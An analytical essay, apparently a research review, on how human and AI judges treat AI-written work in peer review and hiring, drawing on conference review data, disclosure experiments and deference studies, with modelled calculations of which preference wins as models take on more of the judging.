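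Warning writers about AI detection, without consequences, seems to change little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned some of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Both groups pasted most of their text from the chatbot. When judges compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's, they picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. This doesn't measure detection, because both writers had used AI. With so few writers, a couple of unusual pieces could have produced the difference from 50%.

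A penalty from either kind of judge is enough to discourage honesty, because the author usually writes one statement for everyone. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer have equal influence, and the human ignores the statement. When the AI reviewer decides alone, disclosing an AI agent's work lowers an otherwise acceptable paper's chance of acceptance by 16 percentage points, as it did with one of the models that Leysen and colleagues tested. With both reviewers, disclosure then lowers the chance by perhaps 8 points. If an author who is caught loses an otherwise certain acceptance, hiding the AI's work is the better bet whenever the chance of being caught is below 8%. The calculation is the same if the human penalizes disclosure and the AI ignores it. A venue that trained its human reviewers to be fair to AI users would therefore still get dishonest statements if its AI reviewer penalized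 disclosure.

Authors can avoid the penalty by disclosing only part of their AI use, such as reporting the language editing but leaving out the agent that ran the experiments. The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested did not clearly penalize assistance, so an author who expects such a reviewer can gain by describing heavy use as light use. Many of the real disclosure statements in that experiment said that AI had "assisted" or "helped", words that could describe almost any share of the work.

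People sometimes leave AI use undisclosed without intending to hide it. He and Bu mention authors who don't know the rules or can't tell how much AI use requires disclosure. Their method also can't distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI wrote. In a survey of 777 researchers that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, some saw no need to disclose a use they considered appropriate or normal.

Writers and readers also disagree about which uses of AI need to be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people descriptions of AI-assisted writing, from either the writer's or the reader's side. Overall, readers thought disclosure was more necessary than writers did. When the writer had let AI take the lead, readers thought it more necessary still, while writers thought it less necessary. Voluntary disclosure is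 therefore likely to fail in the cases readers most want to know about.

### When only some judges see the statement

Who reads a disclosure depends largely on where it appears. A section inside the paper, as at ICLR, is available to every reviewer and to any model given the whole file. An answer in a submission form or cover letter may reach only the editor, in which case a reviewer who gives the paper to a chatbot does so without the disclosure, possibly without knowing there was one.

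One of the two policies at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, allowed reviewers to feed submissions to privacy-compliant models for help in understanding the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the policy, which forbade reviewers to ask the models to assess the paper's quality. A model used this way doesn't set the score, but a slightly less favorable summary could still affect the score the reviewer gives.

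Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences require the statement but consider withholding it from AI reviewers. Withholding it is easy if the conference runs the model itself, as AAAI did when it attached an AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. It is much harder when reviewers upload files on their own. Removing the statement may not be enough, since other parts of a paper can mention AI use. A few of the models' reviews included comments that the altered statements didn't match the rest of the paper.

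Withholding the disclosure statement removes the model's penalty for AI use but not any preference it may have for AI prose. A reviewer that was too harsh on authors who disclosed AI use could then become too lenient on everyone who used it. When the model sees the statement, the two errors might partly cancel, but only by luck and only for authors who disclose. A conference that hides the statement should therefore also test whether its reviewer favors AI prose.

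When reviewers are human, an author who discloses help with translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and reviewers may hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding disclosures of language help during review, while adding a field to the submission checklist for uses such as generating data or proposing hypotheses. This seems sensible, since a reviewer has more reason to check generated data than corrected grammar. But it only encourages honesty if authors know who will see each answer, because otherwise they will write for the harshest possible reader.

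### Measuring what model judges receive

Nobody seems to have counted how often a model judge has the statement in front of it. For papers, the share is a product:

share of model judgments that include the statement = share of papers with the statement in the file × share of those papers whose statement the model receives

At most 64% of ICLR 2026 papers included a statement on AI use, and the mandatory section should bring that share close to 100% in 2027. How often reviewers' models received the statement is unknown. If they received it for half of the papers that had one, that would be up to 32% of all papers in 2026. Estimates of how much review text AI has written can't show how often this happened, because a reviewer may use a model to polish a review without ever giving it the paper.

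Conferences that run their own AI reviewers could publish what goes into the prompt and log whether each input contained the statement. They could also ask a random sample of reviewers who use their own tools to share their chat records, with a promise not to punish them. A survey alone would probably miss many forbidden uses. Asking authors anonymously what they really used AI for would also help, since a false statement gives a model little information about how AI was used.

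Hiring is harder to examine because outsiders rarely see the applications or the software. An employer could still learn a lot by asking its software supplier which fields of the application form go into the model's prompt.

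## What happened when people and models reviewed the same papers

Machine-learning conferences are the easiest place for outsiders to observe people and models reviewing the same work. A paper often gets some reviews written with a language model and some written without one, and the review site OpenReview publishes many of the scores and comments. ICLR also keeps its rejected papers public, so researchers can follow a paper from its reviews to the decision.

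In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used these records to test whether reviewers who use AI favour papers written with AI. They analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR (2024 and 2025), NeurIPS (2024 and 2025) and ICML (2025).

### How much of peer review AI writes

Nobody recorded which authors and reviewers had used AI, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from word frequencies. Their method treats each text as a mixture of human and AI writing:

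probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in AI text

The estimated AI share is the α that best fits the whole text. The researchers counted a paper or review as AI-aided if α was above 15%. At ICLR 2025, only 3.31% of papers passed this threshold, compared with 26.65% of reviews and about 49% of metareviews, in which area chairs sum up the reviews and recommend a decision.

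The low figure for papers probably understates how many authors used AI. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's count, most papers submitted to ICLR a year later disclosed some use, nearly always for editing. Light editing probably leaves too few traces to reach 15%, so the "human" papers in this analysis must include many that AI had polished. The AI word frequencies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the analysis may also have missed text by other models.

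Other estimates of AI use in reviews come from detection software. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran a commercial detector on every ICLR 2024 review and subtracted its false-alarm rate, which they estimated from reviews written before ChatGPT. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate for ICLR 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* applied another detector to a sample of reviews from ICML 2026, where some reviewers could use AI for limited purposes and others could not use it.

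| Conference | What the researchers counted | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Flagged by a detector, minus false alarms | at least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | Estimated AI share above 15% | 15.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | Estimated AI share above 15% | 26.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | Written entirely by AI | about 21% |
| ICML 2026, papers under the ban | Not classified as human-written | 48% |
| ICML 2026, papers under the limited-use policy | Not classified as human-written | 63% |

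The two figures for ICLR 2024 nearly agree despite coming from different methods, which is reassuring. The later rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The ICML figures may be too high because detectors often flag reviews that a person wrote and AI only polished. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model.

### The apparent favour for AI-aided papers

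ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 rated papers from 1 to 10. At first sight, the averages suggest that AI-aided reviews favour AI-aided papers.

| | Human review | AI-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Ratings were higher in AI-aided reviews for both kinds of paper, but the increase was larger for AI-aided papers. After adjusting for research area, Sharma and colleagues estimated the extra increase at 0.376 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.53. If this effect were real, a bias like the AI–AI bias that Laurito and colleagues found in paper abstracts would already be affecting conference decisions.

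However, the four averages come from different papers. Only 685 of the 74,414 pairs combined an AI-aided paper with an AI-aided review, and those papers may have been better than the AI-aided papers that people reviewed unaided. A second comparison therefore used 10,945 papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On these, AI-aided reviews were 0.244 points higher than human ones for human papers and 0.340 points higher for AI-aided papers. The extra kindness toward AI-aided papers had shrunk to 0.096 points (p = 0.058). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for extra kindness, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

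### Leniency toward weak papers

Sharma and colleagues think the remaining difference is general leniency. They used one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the other reviews. Among papers that scored 3 or lower in that first review, AI-aided reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The gap was close to zero for papers that scored higher.

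AI-aided papers benefit from this leniency more often because more of them are weak. About 52% of the AI-aided papers fell into the lowest band, compared with 28% of the human papers. If AI-aided reviews added 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to the rest, then:

apparent extra kindness = 0.45 × (52% − 28%) ≈ 0.11 points

That is enough to explain all of the 0.096 but not nearly enough to explain the original 0.376, most of which seems to have come from comparing different papers.

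When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper within each quality band, the extra leniency was +0.04, +0.08, −0.09 and +0.37 points, from the weakest papers to the strongest. None of these figures is statistically significant, but the bands held only 173, 66, 65 and 29 AI-aided papers, so the tests could have detected only a large effect.

The pooled comparison is more informative. If the gap between the two kinds of review varies by about 1.5 points from paper to paper, the 95% interval around 0.096 is roughly −0.05 to 0.25. That makes favouritism of 0.376 points unlikely, but a smaller amount is still possible.

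However, when the researchers ran their regression within each quality band, they still found statistically significant extra leniency, of about 0.5 points, toward AI-aided papers of middling quality. This analysis again compares different papers, and a single review is a poor guide to quality. An AI-aided paper with one middling score is more likely than a human paper to be a weak paper that got a generous reviewer. Ordinary leniency toward weak papers could therefore explain part of the effect, but hardly all of it, because that leniency averaged no more than half a point even for the weakest papers.

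The comparisons within the same paper are more trustworthy and show nothing similar, but they cover only 131 middling AI-aided papers. The question is worth settling with more data, because many middling papers are close to the acceptance threshold.

The other conferences add little evidence because OpenReview shows mostly their accepted papers, so leniency toward weak papers can't show up there. The interaction was not significant at NeurIPS 2024 or ICML 2025. At NeurIPS 2025 it was 0.18 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.031), although the researchers describe the NeurIPS results as null. With this many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

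### Human reviewers and AI-aided papers

Reviewers who didn't use AI gave AI-aided papers 4.15 on average and human papers 5.12. This gap is probably not the same penalty found in the disclosure experiments. It can't be a disclosure penalty as defined here, because nobody labelled the papers for the reviewers. Sharma and colleagues sorted them by word frequency long afterwards.

The gap also depended on the quality of the paper. Human reviewers rated AI-aided papers about one point below human ones when the papers had scored low on the review that was set aside, but rated the two kinds about equally when the papers had scored 8 or more. A general dislike of AI writing would presumably have lowered the ratings of strong papers too.

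The simplest explanation is that the weak AI-aided papers were worse than the other weak papers. Inexperienced or hurried authors may rely more on AI, and the lowest band includes both mediocre and hopeless papers. Some reviewers may also have recognised AI prose and held it against a paper they already disliked. The records can't separate these explanations. They also don't measure t, the text effect, because the AI-aided papers differed from the others in research as well as prose.

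### Reviews written entirely by a model

A person who reviews a paper with AI help may ignore or correct the model's suggestions. To see how a model reviews on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 60 AI-aided and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

GPT-4o rated the human papers 1.62 points higher than the real reviewers had, and the AI-aided papers 2.25 points higher. This difference of 0.625 could arise without favouritism, because nearly all of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 6 and 7, whether the paper was good or bad. Going by the averages in the table above, a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 would appear to favour AI-aided papers by 0.97 points. When the researchers repeated the test on accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups are similar, the difference disappeared (−0.04).

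A reviewer who gives every paper about 6.5 also hurts a conference by bringing weak and excellent papers closer to the acceptance threshold. As one of four reviews, that score raises a weak paper's average and lowers an excellent one's. People who used AI in real reviews mostly avoided this problem, because their ratings were less spread out than other reviewers' but were still higher for better papers.

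### From reviews to decisions

Sharma and colleagues also compared the reviews with the final decisions. They counted a review as matching if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. Human reviews matched 77.7% of the time and AI-aided ones 73.8%.

The researchers take this as a sign that human reviews have more influence. Leniency alone could produce the same gap, because ICLR rejects more than two-thirds of papers and a lenient reviewer will disagree with its decisions more often. Among papers that scored 5 on the review set aside, 92% of the AI-aided reviews that didn't match ICLR's decision had recommended accepting a rejected paper.

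Russo Latona and colleagues measured the effect on acceptance more directly. They took ICLR 2024 papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each to a paper on a similar topic with only human reviews. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 plus an AI-assisted review was matched to a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and any third score.

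Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, from a base of 73.6%. The published version, by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), gives the same figure for borderline papers.

That is a noticeable advantage, given that AI-assisted reviews rated the same paper only 0.14 points higher on average. But ICLR did not assign AI use at random, and reviewers who turn to AI may be more lenient anyway, perhaps because they are busy or know less about the topic. The benefit also went to any paper with a reviewer who used AI, whether or not AI had helped to write the paper.

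Area chairs also use AI. After controlling for the average and spread of the ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that papers with an AI-aided metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a chance of about 55% instead of 50%. The published interval is implausibly narrow for about 19,000 papers, so the estimate is less certain than reported. Chairs may also use AI more often when they have already decided to accept, because an acceptance mostly requires a summary while a rejection needs a careful argument.

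GPT-4o was too generous as a reviewer but too harsh as a chair. Given the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, it accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the real chairs had accepted. The chairs who wrote with AI were therefore probably not just copying its verdict.

### Allowing or banning AI at random

ICML 2026 provided the randomised evidence that the ICLR records lack. The submitters of 16,877 papers had agreed to the limited-use policy, which also let reviewers polish their comments with AI. The organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to reviewers who had to work without AI.

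The policy on reviewers' use of AI made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use AI, and area chairs rated those reviews slightly better. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to one of the two policies. When they compared reviews of the same 940 papers under each policy, the scores differed by 0.002 points.

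This seems to contradict the findings from ICLR, but many reviewers ignored the ban. The detector classified about 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban, and 37% for the others. The policy therefore changed the share of reviews with AI text by only about 22 points, and its effect on scores has to be scaled up accordingly:

effect of AI text in a review ≈ effect of the policy ÷ change in the share of reviews with AI text

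The unrounded effect of the policy was about 0.014 points. Dividing by 0.22 gives 0.06, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.2. This assumes the policy affected scores only through AI text that the detector could find. On a six-point scale, the interval easily includes leniency as small as that at ICLR, so the two sets of results are compatible. The experiment does make a large average effect unlikely.

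It also applies mainly to reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the policy. Someone who would have a chatbot write the whole review under either rule doesn't affect the comparison. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers who were allowed to use AI only for limited purposes reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

The ICML comparison doesn't separate papers by how much AI their authors used, so it can't show whether AI-aided reviews favour AI-aided papers. Sharma and colleagues had warned that pairing authors and reviewers who both accept AI could let in more weak AI-aided papers. The overall acceptance rate shows no sign of this, but it could have stayed the same even if AI-aided papers had gained places at the expense of others.

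### An official AI review for every paper

AAAI, by contrast, openly added AI reviews for its 2026 conference. Each paper received one AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in several stages, ran code to check the mathematics and searched for related work. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

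The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so a lenient model couldn't directly raise a paper's average score, but its review could still influence the people who read it. Among committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. The 13.8% could matter if those papers were borderline. But every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews changed any decisions.

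The pilot also tested how people judge reviews labelled as AI-made. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. On those six criteria, any penalty for the label was smaller than the advantage of the AI text over the human text. Respondents thought the AI reviews were worse at separating major problems from minor ones and more likely to contain errors.

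This is a useful counterexample to the first view, with some caveats. Answering the survey was voluntary. Authors also liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, and may have resented them less because the reviews didn't score their papers.

The AAAI system caught 64% of the errors that Biswas and colleagues inserted into published papers, while a single prompt to a model caught 43%. Sharma and colleagues also used a single prompt for their GPT-4o reviews, which gave every paper nearly the same score, so a better system might distinguish more between papers. The AAAI system was weaker at judging importance. It caught only 45% of the errors that concerned a paper's significance, and the most common complaint in the written comments was that it judged novelty and impact poorly.

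### Crossing author and reviewer at random

None of these studies randomised AI use by both authors and reviewers. A conference could do so with volunteers. A model would rewrite the prose of each manuscript without changing its results, and the organisers would then randomly decide which version each reviewer saw and whether that reviewer worked with AI. Every paper would exist in both versions, so weak research could no longer masquerade as an effect of AI prose. The quantity of interest is the one that Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate:

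extra kindness = (AI-aided review − human review, for the AI version) − (AI-aided review − human review, for the human version)

The human reviews alone would measure the text effect in people for whole papers, which the ICLR records can't do. Adding a randomly assigned AI-use statement would also measure the disclosure penalty with human reviewers, which the experiment by Leysen and colleagues lacked. The organisers would need to provide the AI tool and log its use, since the ban at ICML shows that instructions alone aren't enough.

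The number of reviews needed depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. If scores for the same version of a paper have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about 1,500 reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting extra leniency of 0.376 points. Detecting 0.1 points with the same probability would take about 21,000. Reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for ICML's main track in 2026, so even the larger test is possible, though it would require about 23% as many reviews as the whole track.

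As an easier first step, ICML's organisers could estimate how much AI text each paper in their randomised sample contains, and check whether the policy affected the scores of AI-aided papers more than those of other papers.

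## Which preference prevails as models take over more of the judging

An employer can let people and models share a decision by averaging their scores or having a model pick a shortlist for people to choose from. The numbers in the next two parts are invented unless they come from a named experiment. They show which conditions matter but don't predict real outcomes.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose models hold a share s of the weight in the average score. People have a text effect of +0.1 and a disclosure penalty of 0.4. Models like AI prose slightly more, with a text effect of +0.2, and have the same penalty. Then:

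combined net effect = (1 − s) × people's net effect + s × models' net effect

As before, the penalty counts only for judges who know that AI made the work.

| Who knows that AI made the work | People decide alone (s = 0%) | Equal weight (s = 50%) | Models decide alone (s = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| People and models | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Only people | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
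| Only models | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

AI work leads at every value of s if neither people nor models know that it is AI-made, and trails at every value if both know. In these two cases, giving models more weight changes only the size of the gap. If only people know, AI work trails at first but leads once models hold more than 60% of the weight. An employer could easily end up in this position, for example if applicants mention AI use in a cover letter that the recruiter reads but the screening software never receives.

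When only the models receive labels showing which work is AI-made, giving models more weight in the judging hurts AI work, which loses its lead once they hold more than a third of the weight. This situation is probably rarer today, though machine-readable marks on AI text could make it more common.

With these numbers, handing decisions to models helps AI work overtake human work only if people know about the AI use and models don't. But with the numbers for GPT-4's product descriptions, for example, a shift to models would reverse the outcome even if nobody disclosed the AI use.

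People also rarely know about every case of AI use. If they find out about a share d of the AI-made applications, their average net effect is t − d × p. Models need 60% of the weight to put AI work ahead when people always find out, but only 33% when people find out half the time. If people find out in fewer than a quarter of cases, AI work leads on average even when people decide alone. But individual applicants fare very differently under human judges, who take 0.3 points off those who disclose AI use and give 0.1 extra to those who don't.

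The stated weights can also be misleading if people and models spread their scores differently. In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 1.6 for people and 0.4 for models. An employer might rescale both to the same spread so that each judge has a fair influence on the ranking. People's −0.3 then becomes about −0.19 standard deviations, while the models' +0.2 becomes +0.5. When only people know about the AI use, AI work now comes out ahead once models have more than about 27% of the weight, instead of 60%. Rescaling is good practice in general, but it magnifies the bias of a judge who gives nearly everyone the same score.

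### Filtering before people choose

Averaging requires both judges to see every application. With a large pool, an employer may prefer to have a model make the first cut. Suppose 500 people apply with AI-written applications and 500 with human-written ones, and the two groups are equally good. The model passes 140 of the AI-written applications and 60 of the human-written ones, so 70% of those that pass are AI-written. That share is within the range suggested by the résumé simulation described earlier.

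People then fill 20 places from the 200 survivors. They know who used AI, and they give each AI candidate half the chance of a human candidate. The stages combine by multiplication:

AI places ÷ human places = applicant ratio × ratio of pass rates × ratio of chances with people

The ratio of AI to human applicants chosen is 1 × (28% ÷ 12%) × 0.5, or about 1.17. AI applicants therefore take about 11 of the 20 places, even though the people making the final choice are strongly biased against them. To split the places equally, those people would have to cut an AI applicant's chance to 43% of a human applicant's.

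Now suppose the model rejects only 100 applications, 30 by AI and 70 by people.

| | Model passes 200 | Model passes 900 |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications that pass | 140 | 470 |
| Human applications that pass | 60 | 430 |
| AI places if people ignore AI use | 14 of 20 | about 10 of 20 |
| AI places if people halve AI candidates' chances | about 11 of 20 | about 7 of 20 |

The model's preference for AI writing is nearly as strong in the second case as in the first. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, AI applications lead by 0.59 standard deviations in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Most of the difference in outcome comes from the share of applicants the filter rejects. A filter that passes nine in ten applicants gives AI applications little advantage, because almost everyone gets through.

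If each stage multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the order of the stages doesn't affect the result, so judging last gives no extra influence. If people made the first cut and the model chose from what remained, the same three factors would still give 1.17.

In practice, changing the order of the judges usually changes the factors, because the first judge often has to reject most of the pool, and a preference has far more effect when few candidates are accepted. If scores follow a bell curve, a human penalty that halves an AI candidate's chance when people accept one applicant in ten lowers it by only about 7% when they accept nine in ten. This is one reason it matters which judge screens the largest pool. A model that gives finely graded scores can also reject most candidates over very small differences, as Jev's expected ratings did with papers.

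Order also affects who sees the disclosure. If the model passes on only a score and a short summary, the recruiter may never see the applicant's statement about AI use. Without that statement, recruiters can't apply the penalty, and applicants who used AI take 14 places instead of 11. If recruiters had read the full applications first, the penalty would have applied.

The calculation has so far left out a partial correction. The two groups were equally good when they applied, but those who passed were not, because human-written applications had to meet a higher standard. Suppose the model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with people's own judgments, roughly what Li and colleagues found in their simulated peer review. The 60 human applicants who passed would then seem about 0.23 standard deviations better to people than the 140 AI applicants who passed. That is close to the pooled penalty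 of 0.24 for AI-labelled creative writing in the experiments by Raj and colleagues.

With this difference in quality and no penalty, people would give AI applicants about 12 of the 20 places instead of 14. If people also applied a penalty of 0.24, AI applicants would get about 10, an even split. A fairly biased filter followed by careful people could therefore produce a roughly even result, but only if the people judge for themselves.

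### When people follow the model's verdict

Seeing a model's recommendation may change a recruiter's mind. Neither of the two most relevant experiments concerned AI authorship, so applying them here takes some inference.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants in the United States chose candidates for 16 jobs. Each list had two qualified white men, two qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. They did this once without advice and three times with recommendations from what they believed was an AI. The researchers set these recommendations themselves, with no racial bias, a moderate bias copied from real models, or a severe bias that favoured one group every time.

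The results for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and systems analyst, show how closely people followed.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
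| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no preference without advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever direction it went. Even those who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often changed their choices in response.

This is strong evidence that advice affects choices between equal candidates, but it probably overstates how much people defer in general. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and anyone choosing three people had to take more from one group than the other. Following the advice was an easy way to break the tie, and it had no consequences for the participants, who weren't hiring for their own teams. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether people amplify or correct an AI's bias.

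In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the candidates did differ in quality. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people screen 48 real submissions to its 2024 health challenge, allowing two and a half minutes per submission. Seventy-two of the screeners were staff, judges or others connected with the programme, and most of the rest were students. The screeners made some decisions with no recommendation, some with GPT-4's verdict alone, and some with its verdict and reasons.

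| GPT-4's verdict | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement after seeing the verdict | Agreement after seeing the verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Both | 54% | 73% | 75% |

People who would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway tell us nothing about deference. A better measure is how many of those who would have disagreed came over to its side:

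share who follow = (agreement with advice − agreement without) ÷ (100% − agreement without)

This is about 35% for GPT-4's rejections with the bare verdict, 44% for its rejections with reasons, and about 45% for its passes. The same calculation gives roughly 81% for severe bias in the hiring experiment's high-status jobs. All these figures assume that advice never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. The gap makes sense if people defer more when they have no strong opinion.

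The screeners also deferred more to reasons on questions of opinion. When GPT-4 rejected submissions on subjective grounds, screeners who hadn't seen its verdict passed 76% of them. Seeing the verdict alone lowered that rate by 20 percentage points, and seeing it with reasons lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected submissions on factual grounds, adding reasons made no detectable difference. Experts responded to the advice much as the other screeners did. A preference for AI prose would presumably show up in judgments of opinion, where a fluent explanation seems to have the most influence.

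People who follow a model's advice also take on its strictness. MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the submissions, so the researchers had GPT-4 pass only those that scored at least 75% confidence on each criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 42% of the submissions, while screeners without its advice passed 68%. Screeners passed 62% when they saw only its verdict and 57% when they also saw its reasons. If the model had favoured AI-written applications, a stricter threshold would also have increased their advantage, as in the filter calculation.

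Following a model's advice can improve decisions. A later conference paper by Lane and colleagues, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI advice made better decisions than the group without it, although explanations brought no improvement over a verdict alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only verdicts without explanations improved decisions. Explanations led people to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. People who had read them were also less likely to override GPT-4 when it was wrong.

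Other recent evidence also suggests that a convincing explanation isn't much of a safeguard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of varying persuasiveness had no meaningful effect on people's accuracy compared with a prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to notice when the AI was wrong. If an employer asks the model to justify its shortlist to help recruiters catch its biases, the recruiters may agree with the model more often without hiring any better.

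### What deference does to the balance

Deference can be added to the averaging calculation. If people move a fraction f of the way from their own score to the model's, the model has some influence even over the part of the decision that people officially control:

model's effective share = s + f × (1 − s)

When only people know about the AI use, AI work breaks even if the model's score has 60% of the weight. If people move their own scores 40% of the way toward the model's, the required weight falls to 33%. If they move 60% of the way, it falls to zero, so disclosed AI work would face no net disadvantage even if people disliked it and made every decision themselves. About 40% of people followed GPT-4 in the MIT Solve experiment, but that figure counts people who switched a yes-or-no decision, so it is at best a rough guide to how far a score would move.

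Deference has less effect in the filter calculation because the model has already had most of its influence by choosing the shortlist. Suppose people trust the model enough to fill 40% of the 20 places in the shortlist's 7-to-3 ratio, and fill the rest as before. AI applicants then take about 12 places instead of 11.

Whether people would defer to a model as much on AI authorship depends partly on how visible its preference is. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says participants were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. A preference for AI prose is harder to notice than a preference for white applicants, because a list of names doesn't reveal who used a chatbot. This suggests that people would defer more. But participants in the hiring experiment had no preference between the groups without AI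 advice, whereas many people have a reason to resist the model's preference when a candidate discloses AI use. ICLR reviewers who wrote with AI also seem to have tempered its leniency instead of copying its scores.

Following a model's advice doesn't always favour AI work. If the model is given a disclosure statement and marks the application down for it, people who follow the advice will pass on that penalty, even if they never see the statement themselves.

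Telling recruiters about a model's preference might help them correct it, but their incentives could discourage them from doing so. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders who received an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. However, when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. A recruiter who has to fill vacancies quickly may likewise prefer not to learn why the model shortlisted the candidates it did.

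Deference may also grow as models improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that organisations will find it more costly to motivate people to check an AI as it becomes more reliable. Mistakes become rare and unpredictable, so most checks find nothing. Checking is especially unlikely to reveal a preference for AI prose, because the applicants it favours may well be competent and nobody hears again from those it rejects.

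### How much judging models already do

People repeat the available figures on hiring more confidently than the evidence warrants. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 Forbes article for the claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use some form of automated screening. That could include a simple keyword filter, which would favor AI prose only if it contained the right keywords. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, say that AI use in hiring has continued to grow and that few laws require audits for discrimination.

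The share of companies that let software reject applicants by itself is a more useful number. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In the university's article, Wilson says that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants this way. The two figures are compatible, although the first covers all companies and the second only those that use AI tools. One survey by a careers website is also weak evidence.

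If these figures are roughly right, most employers keep a person involved, but "human review" can describe very different practices. A recruiter may read every application before looking at the model's ranking, or may glance at the bottom of the list and approve the rejections. The official policy is the same, but the model's influence could be small in the first case and is close to 100% in the second.

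In *BiasLab* (2026), models tested on workplace questions uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, which is a minor reason to expect the practice to spread. The paper sensibly advises organisations not to rely on a model's answer when deciding whether to use one for recruitment.

Cheong and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Texas had started using AI to grade written answers on its standardised school tests, with systems trained to mirror human scorers. A system that does this well would copy the scorers' tastes, including any dislike of chatbot prose, and need not be a general language model. Pupils in a supervised test also have little chance to use AI, so a preference for AI-made work would rarely matter. Homework and application essays are more worrying because students can write them with one chatbot and teachers or admissions officers can grade them with another, though the Texas case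 doesn't show how often this happens.

MIT Solve has used a model-first filter on real applications. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates how likely each application is to advance, then passes it, fails it or sends it to staff for review. Staff rejected 59% to 73% of the applications they reviewed, depending on the topic, and only 3% of the reviewed applications reached the semifinals. MIT Solve is therefore considering a stricter threshold, which would leave fewer applications for staff to read.

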